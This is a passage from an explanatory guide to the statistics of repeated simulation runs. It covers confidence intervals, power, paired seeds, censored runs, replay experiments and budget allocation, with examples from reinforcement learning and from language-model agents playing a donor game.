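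Later generations of the same run don't add independent observations. In *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025) picture the results as a table with one row per run and one column per time step. Each state of a simulation depends on the previous one, so entries in a row aren't independent of each other, unlike entries in a column.

Even with one figure per run, the mean and its standard error can be misleading. In the earlier example of three populations with 5,000 units and two with 500, the mean is 3,200 and its standard error is about 1,100. With 500 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 100, but no population would be close to the mean.

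In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms to control simulated robots, 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Many of the distributions of results were lopsided or had two peaks, and only about a third were compatible with a bell curve. Reporting the standard deviation can hide failures. On one task, 30 percent of the runs failed, and all of those runs were more than one standard deviation from the mean.

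When runs can end in only two ways, the rarer ending always lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, whatever the task. A researcher whose runs split into two groups should therefore report the share that reached each outcome, such as "three of five runs ended above 1,000 units", and choose the cutoff before seeing the results. A plot of every run's final value lets readers try another cutoff.

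### What five runs can show

Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. This is the exact 95 percent interval, which leaves out only those rates that would make so high or so low a count very unlikely. The interval shrinks slowly:

| Result | 95 percent interval for the true success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | $51 |
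| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | $204 |
| 30 of 50 | 45% to 74% | $511 |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | $1,021 |

Even 100 runs barely show that Claude succeeds more often than it fails, if its true rate is 60 percent.

Five runs can also miss an outcome altogether. If 20 percent of populations collapse, there is a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five will. With 14 runs ($143), the chance of seeing at least one collapse rises to 95 percent. If the true success rate is 60 percent, all the runs will end the same way in about one five-run study in 11, leaving researchers no reason to suspect a split.

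A claim that failures are rare needs many more runs, because the evidence for it is the absence of failures. If 5 percent of populations failed, the probability of seeing no failures in 59 runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Fifty-nine clean runs ($602) therefore put the failure rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Five clean runs only put it below 45 percent. For 20 or more clean runs, three divided by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

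Researchers can test a claim about a trend with the sign test, which compares the numbers of rises and falls with what a fair coin would produce. Cooperation fell in all five GPT-4o runs. The two-sided p-value, which also counts the chance of five rises, is 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A sixth decline would have lowered it to 0.03. If cooperation really declines in 80 percent of runs, a researcher needs 20 runs to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

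### Comparing two models

Claude succeeded in three of five runs and GPT-4o in none of five. Randomly shuffling the ten results between the two models would produce a split at least this uneven one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). With five runs per model, the split must be at least four successes to none, or five to one, to be significant.

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose one model truly succeeds in 60 percent of runs and another in 20 percent, a very large difference. A study with five runs per model would detect it only 14 percent of the time. By the usual formula, 80 percent power requires 23 runs per model, or 97 per model if the true rates are 60 and 40 percent.

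Both figures are slightly too low because the formula approximates the success counts with a smooth curve. With the exact test, the first comparison needs 27 runs per model, which costs $551 for two models at Claude's price. The second needs between 102 and 108 runs per model. This is a range because successes come in whole numbers, so adding one run can slightly lower the power. At 108 runs per model, the second comparison costs $2,205.

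Studies that compare more models need even more runs. Comparing three models in pairs takes three tests, and each could produce a false positive. If the researcher corrects for this by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by three, each model needs 30 runs instead of 23.

Comparing final scores can take fewer runs than comparing success counts, because a count doesn't record how far each run ended from the cutoff. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, comparing them can give the same statistical power with about 14 runs per model instead of 23, or about 62 instead of 97. A rank test doesn't assume a normal distribution. If all five Claude populations had ended richer than all five GPT-4o populations, the test would give a p-value of 0.008, even though the success counts are not significantly different.

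Comparing average scores is different from comparing success rates, because a model can score higher on average without becoming cooperative more often. Comparing scores also no longer reduces the number of runs needed when runs split into two tight groups, since a score then carries little more information than "success" or "failure".

### What reinforcement learning researchers learned about seeds

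Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train programs by trial and error with rewards, met the same problem in the 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same program and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They first presented the sets to readers as two different algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2".

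Their next example compared two algorithms that did differ. After five pilot runs of each, they calculated that if the true difference were as large as the one they saw, they would fail to detect it 51 percent of the time with five runs of each and 19 percent of the time with ten. When they collected ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

Colas and colleagues also warn against relying on a small pilot. Five runs often underestimate the spread in results, which leads researchers to plan too few runs for the main study. In one of their examples, an unlucky but ordinary pilot would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the calculation calls for. Their calculations cover average scores, but small pilots are also unreliable for success counts. Three successes in five pilot runs, for example,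 are consistent with a very wide range of true success rates.

In 2021, deep reinforcement learning studies still typically used three to ten runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller sets from those runs to see how much the results varied. The median score across games, the measure researchers mostly used, required closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many thought were enough.

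Because few laboratories could afford many runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended three ways to report a handful of runs honestly: give intervals instead of single figures, plot the whole distribution of scores, and use an average that ignores the top and bottom quarter. The first two suit generational simulations well, but the third does not, because if a fifth of the populations collapse, the average could leave out all of them.

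The arithmetic has not changed since. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the standard formula for comparing two averages with 80 percent power:

runs per condition = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference between conditions takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. In the persona experiment of Ye and colleagues, one format had a standard deviation of about 35 points. If both conditions varied that much, detecting a 10-point difference would take almost 200 runs per condition.

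### Giving both conditions the same luck

A researcher can sometimes get the same precision from fewer runs by exposing both conditions to the same chance events. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) examines when this helps, using a simulated economy of 100 households in which a learning program sets the taxes. Sharma ran the economy with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, then calculated the difference between the two versions for each seed.

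If the two conditions have equal variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the paired outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9, one paired run gives as much precision as ten unpaired runs. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

Sharma's correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With pairing, the 95 percent interval was a fall of between 0.027 and 0.052. When he analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent, the interval ran from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so he couldn't have said whether inequality fell. He suspects that the seed largely decides which of a few tax regimes the program learns, and that the basic income then changes only the details.

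His method assumes that the seed fixes everything random in the simulation. With language models it usually doesn't, so although Pilgrim and colleagues used the same ten seeds in all three conditions, only some of the random events matched.

The neutral control for the donor game described earlier would also pair runs, by starting both conditions with identical founders. How much this helps depends on how long chance differences between founders affect later generations. In the simple equation where each generation's lead is *a* times the previous one, the correlation between paired runs at generation 10 equals the founders' share of the variance. A study that needs 100 runs per condition without pairing would still need 100 with pairing if *a* is 0.5, but 90 if *a* is 1 and 44 if *a* is 1.5.

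Pairing therefore helps most where early chance matters most, and the correlation between paired runs measures how much the founders matter. When each run is scored as a success or a failure, only pairs with different outcomes show which condition does better. Six such pairs, all favouring the same condition, give a p-value of 0.03.

### How many generations

*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) identifies three choices that affect how reliable a simulation study is: how many runs to do, how many steps each run should last, and how many early steps to discard because the starting conditions still dominate them. Researchers often make all three choices by habit.

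Pangallo and colleagues describe a well-known simulation of a bird population that used ten runs of 20 years, after discarding two years as a warm-up. When the birds' chance of survival falls below a certain level, the population tends to die out, but this can take longer than two years. The original analysis missed the sharp change at that level because its warm-up was too short.

Starting runs from opposite extremes directly tests whether the starting point still matters. In the donor game, half the runs could start with the 12 strategies from a population that ended up cooperative, and half with the 12 from a population that collapsed. If both halves later contain the same share of cooperative populations, the starting point no longer affects that outcome.

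Suppose that in each generation a selfish population becomes cooperative with probability *u*, and a cooperative one collapses with probability *v*. The difference between the two halves then shrinks like this:

difference after *g* generations = (1 − *u* − *v*)^*g*

If *u* is 10 percent and *v* is 5 percent, a fifth of the original difference remains after ten generations. With the longer waits in the earlier example of 12 agents (450 generations for free riding and 5,400 for cooperation), 98 percent remains after ten generations, and the difference takes about 290 generations to halve. Shrinking it to 5 percent of its original size would take about 1,240 generations and cost about $1,270 per run.

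If runs from two different starts have not converged by generation 10, a researcher can say only that the start matters for at least that long. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that they have converged, since a small study could easily miss a gap of 30 percentage points. Showing that the gap is smaller than 20 points takes about 50 runs from each start when the share of cooperative runs is close to half in both groups.

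Another way to study long-run behaviour is to cut one very long run into stretches. The software that Pangallo and colleagues describe can do this, or use many shorter runs with the early part removed. One long run needs only one warm-up, but it is risky for a population that may stay in one state for hundreds of generations, because every stretch would then give similar results and the finding would look far more certain than it is. Several runs from different starts would reveal this problem.

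#### Runs that end too early

Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the cooperative population collapses. Such a run shows only that the collapse takes longer than the run lasted.

Suppose a researcher follows 20 cooperative populations for 50 generations. Four collapse, at generations 10, 20, 30 and 40, and 16 survive to the end. If the risk of collapse is constant, the average time to collapse is the total number of generations observed divided by the number of collapses. The four populations that collapsed contribute 100 generations and the other 16 contribute 800, so the average is 900/4, or 225 generations. Averaging only the four collapse times gives 25 generations, which is too low because it ignores the populations that survived.

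A researcher who sees no collapses can still set an upper limit on the risk of collapse. After 300 generations without one, counted across all runs, the researcher can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent per generation, and therefore that cooperation lasts more than 100 generations on average. The 300 generations would cost about $306, whether split into 30 runs of ten generations or three runs of 100.

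Many short runs are equivalent to fewer long ones only if the risk of cooperation collapsing stays constant across generations. In Axelrod's metanorms game the risk changed, because vengefulness had to drift down before a bold mutant could do any damage. Even a thousand short runs may not reveal a risk that takes 50 generations to build up. A graph of the share of populations still cooperative at each generation, counting each run only for as long as it lasted, would show whether the risk rises.

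If a researcher ends runs once they look stable and continues the doubtful ones, the unfinished runs are no longer typical, and the calculation above gives the wrong answer. All runs have to be the same length, or at least a length that doesn't depend on how they are going.

### Restarting from a saved generation

Two finished runs may differ in hundreds of ways, and you can't tell from their final states which early event made them diverge. Blount and colleagues addressed this problem in bacteria by reviving frozen ancestors. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) turns their method into a guide for computer simulations.

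The researcher picks an outcome and a run in which it happened, then saves the population at several points along that run. From each point, the researcher restarts many copies with the same settings but new random numbers. The share of copies that reach the outcome is the population's potential at that point. If the potential jumps from one point to the next, something important happened between them.

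Suppose a researcher restarts 20 copies of a successful Claude run after each of generations 1, 4 and 7, and 12, 12 and 19 of them, respectively, become cooperative. The outcome was still open after generation 4 and nearly settled after generation 7. The jump from 12 to 19 is significant (p = 0.02), though a jump from 12 to 16 would not be. The experiment costs about $368, since each copy plays only the remaining generations. The researcher can then restart copies after generations 5 and 6 to find more precisely when the outcome settled, which is how Ferguson and Lalejini recommend searching long histories. They also advise running every copy to the same final generation as the original, so that all have equal time.

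Potential may not rise steadily, and it can change without any visible change. In an example with evolving computer programs, Ferguson and Lalejini found that a population's potential to solve a problem sometimes rose when its fitness did not. In the donor game, the decisive step could similarly be a new rule for handling free riders that had not yet affected anyone's resources.

The method suits outcomes that are uncertain at the start. If all 50 runs succeed, there is no turning point to find. It also needs a complete record. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend saving the whole population rather than a typical member, particularly when individuals affect each other's success, as donors and recipients do. Most language-model simulations can't recreate a lost record from a seed, so the program should save every agent's strategy, score and name in every generation. The model must also stay the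 same, or a model update could cause a change in potential.

Restarts also test the founders' influence better than comparing finished runs does. A researcher could restart 27 copies of a failed run and 27 of a successful one from the end of generation 1, at a cost of about $496. This would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20 and 60 percent, but it would show only that those two groups of founders differ. To learn which feature of the founders matters, the researcher could change one thing in a saved population, such as its most generous strategy, and restart it with and without the change. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay.

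A turning point in one run is a single observation, even if finding it took many copies of that run. Showing that populations usually settle between generations 4 and 7 requires replaying several runs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The cost of a run grows roughly in proportion to both the number of agents and the number of generations. With $1,000, a researcher could choose among these designs:

| Agents | Generations | Runs | What the design is good for |
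|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 97 | Measures the success rate at generation 10 to within about 10 percentage points |
| 12 | 100 | 9 | Can detect slow collapses and recoveries, but five successes in nine runs leave a range of 21% to 86% |
| 120 | 10 | 9 | Shows how larger populations behave, with the same wide range |

For most claims about how often something happens, extra compute is best used for more runs. Longer runs are worthwhile if the claim is about persistence, or if the populations are still changing when the runs end. Larger populations make sense when the claim is about population size, or when the real system has many agents. They don't replace additional runs, because 120 agents with a shared history still count as one observation.

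Testing whether larger populations vary less means comparing two spreads, which is harder than comparing two averages. If agents are independent and the results follow a bell curve, the spread with 120 agents should be about a third of the spread with 12. Nine runs of each size, at a cost of about $1,011, would detect this difference 86 percent of the time. They would usually fail to detect a spread that fell by only a quarter, as in the earlier example where agents shared a common influence.

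A researcher could split the budget between two stages, starting with 50 runs of ten generations ($511), then choosing five successes and five failures at random and continuing them to generation 50 ($408). The first stage estimates the success rate, and the second checks whether success or failure lasts. Choosing at random matters because selecting the most stable-looking populations would make collapse seem rarer than it is.

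None of these designs varies the prompt or the set of stored strategies. If the claim is about a model in general, some of the 50 runs should use other reasonable prompts, and researchers who use stored strategies should generate several sets of them.

### Why there is no universal number

Someone might object that all these figures depend on assumptions, and that no number of runs is right for every simulation. The literature bears this out. The experimenters behind *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* declined to recommend a specific number. Other studies arrived at very different ones:

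- *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) found that the variation between runs settled after about five runs per setting.
- *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) judged 100 runs sufficient for a model of damaged cells.
- *SPSC* (2019) calculated 3,600 for a model of predators and prey, and more than seven million for a much more precise estimate.

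Five runs may be too few for a single setting, because the five-run figure is an average over 200 different settings. An average of 200 measurements can settle quickly while each one remains very uncertain.

The number of runs needed can change within one simulation. Pangallo and colleagues reanalysed a model of households in an Arizona valley between the years 800 and 1350, which earlier researchers had run 15 times. About 20 runs were enough for the quiet early period, but the years from 1050 to 1150 needed between 100 and 600. With 15 runs, the model seemed to agree with the historical record in those years only because its margin of error was so wide, and more runs showed that it didn't agree. A donor-game study may likewise need few runs to describe the first generation and many to describe the tenth, after the populations have diverged.

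Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose choosing the number of runs based on the simulation's output. They start with at least 30 runs, add one at a time, and stop once the variance hardly changes over a fixed number of further runs. They also reject p-values for simulations, because adding runs can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

The complaint about p-values is fair for simulations that take little compute, and it supports reporting the size of a difference along with its interval. It is weaker when a study has five runs per model and the danger is too little data. The stopping rule is also weak for rare outcomes. If 5 percent of populations collapse, there is a 21 percent chance that the first 30 runs contain no collapse. The variance of the success rate is then zero, and the rule may stop before the first failure appears. Fifty-nine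 runs would be a safer minimum if rare failures matter.

Secchi and Seri found that most of the organizational simulations they reviewed had too few runs and some had too many. They advise a power of 95 percent at a significance level of 0.01, which is stricter than the usual 80 percent at 0.05. With the simpler formula, their standard requires 50 runs per model instead of 23 to distinguish 60 percent from 20 percent, and about 220 instead of 97 to distinguish 60 percent from 40 percent. Their standard seems reasonable for numerical agents, which take little compute, but demanding for language models.

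The objection is right about simulations in general, but a study still has to justify its number of runs. Researchers can work out that number once they have stated the claim, the smallest difference that would matter and the acceptable risk of error. Some language-model studies have moved in this direction. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 independent runs of a simulated online forum, on the grounds that researchers should describe the variation between runs instead of averaging it away.

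### Claims and minimum designs

The table assumes 95 percent confidence and, for tests of a difference, 80 percent power. Runs within a condition are independent, and each has its own founders except in designs where runs share them.

| Claim | Minimum design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This outcome is possible | 1 run | The full record of the run, the prompt and the exact model version |
| Identical runs can end differently | 2 runs with opposite endings; 14 runs to be likely to see an ending that has a 20% chance | The ending of every run, and the cutoff between endings |
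| Cooperation tends to rise | 20 runs, if it rises in 80% of them | How many runs rose and how many fell |
| Cooperation succeeds in about this share of runs | About 100 runs for a margin of 10 points | The number of successes and the exact interval |
| Failure is rare | 59 runs without a failure, for a rate below 5% | The number of failures and the highest rate they allow |
| One model succeeds more often than another | 27 runs per model for 60% against 20%; 102 to 108 for 60% against 40% | Both counts and an interval for the difference |
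| Selection causes the trend | Runs with and without selection, paired by founders; the number depends on the correlation | The difference within each pair, and the correlation |
| The outcome was settled by a certain generation | 20 restarts from each of at least three saved generations, in several runs | The share of restarts that reach the outcome from each generation |
| The starting point stops mattering | About 50 runs from each of two opposite starts, to show a gap below 20 points | The success rate from each start, generation by generation |
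| Cooperation lasts more than 100 generations on average | 300 generations without a collapse, including some runs well over 100 generations long | Every collapse time, and the length of every unfinished run |
| Larger populations vary less | 9 runs at each size, if the spread falls to a third | The spread at each size, with its interval |
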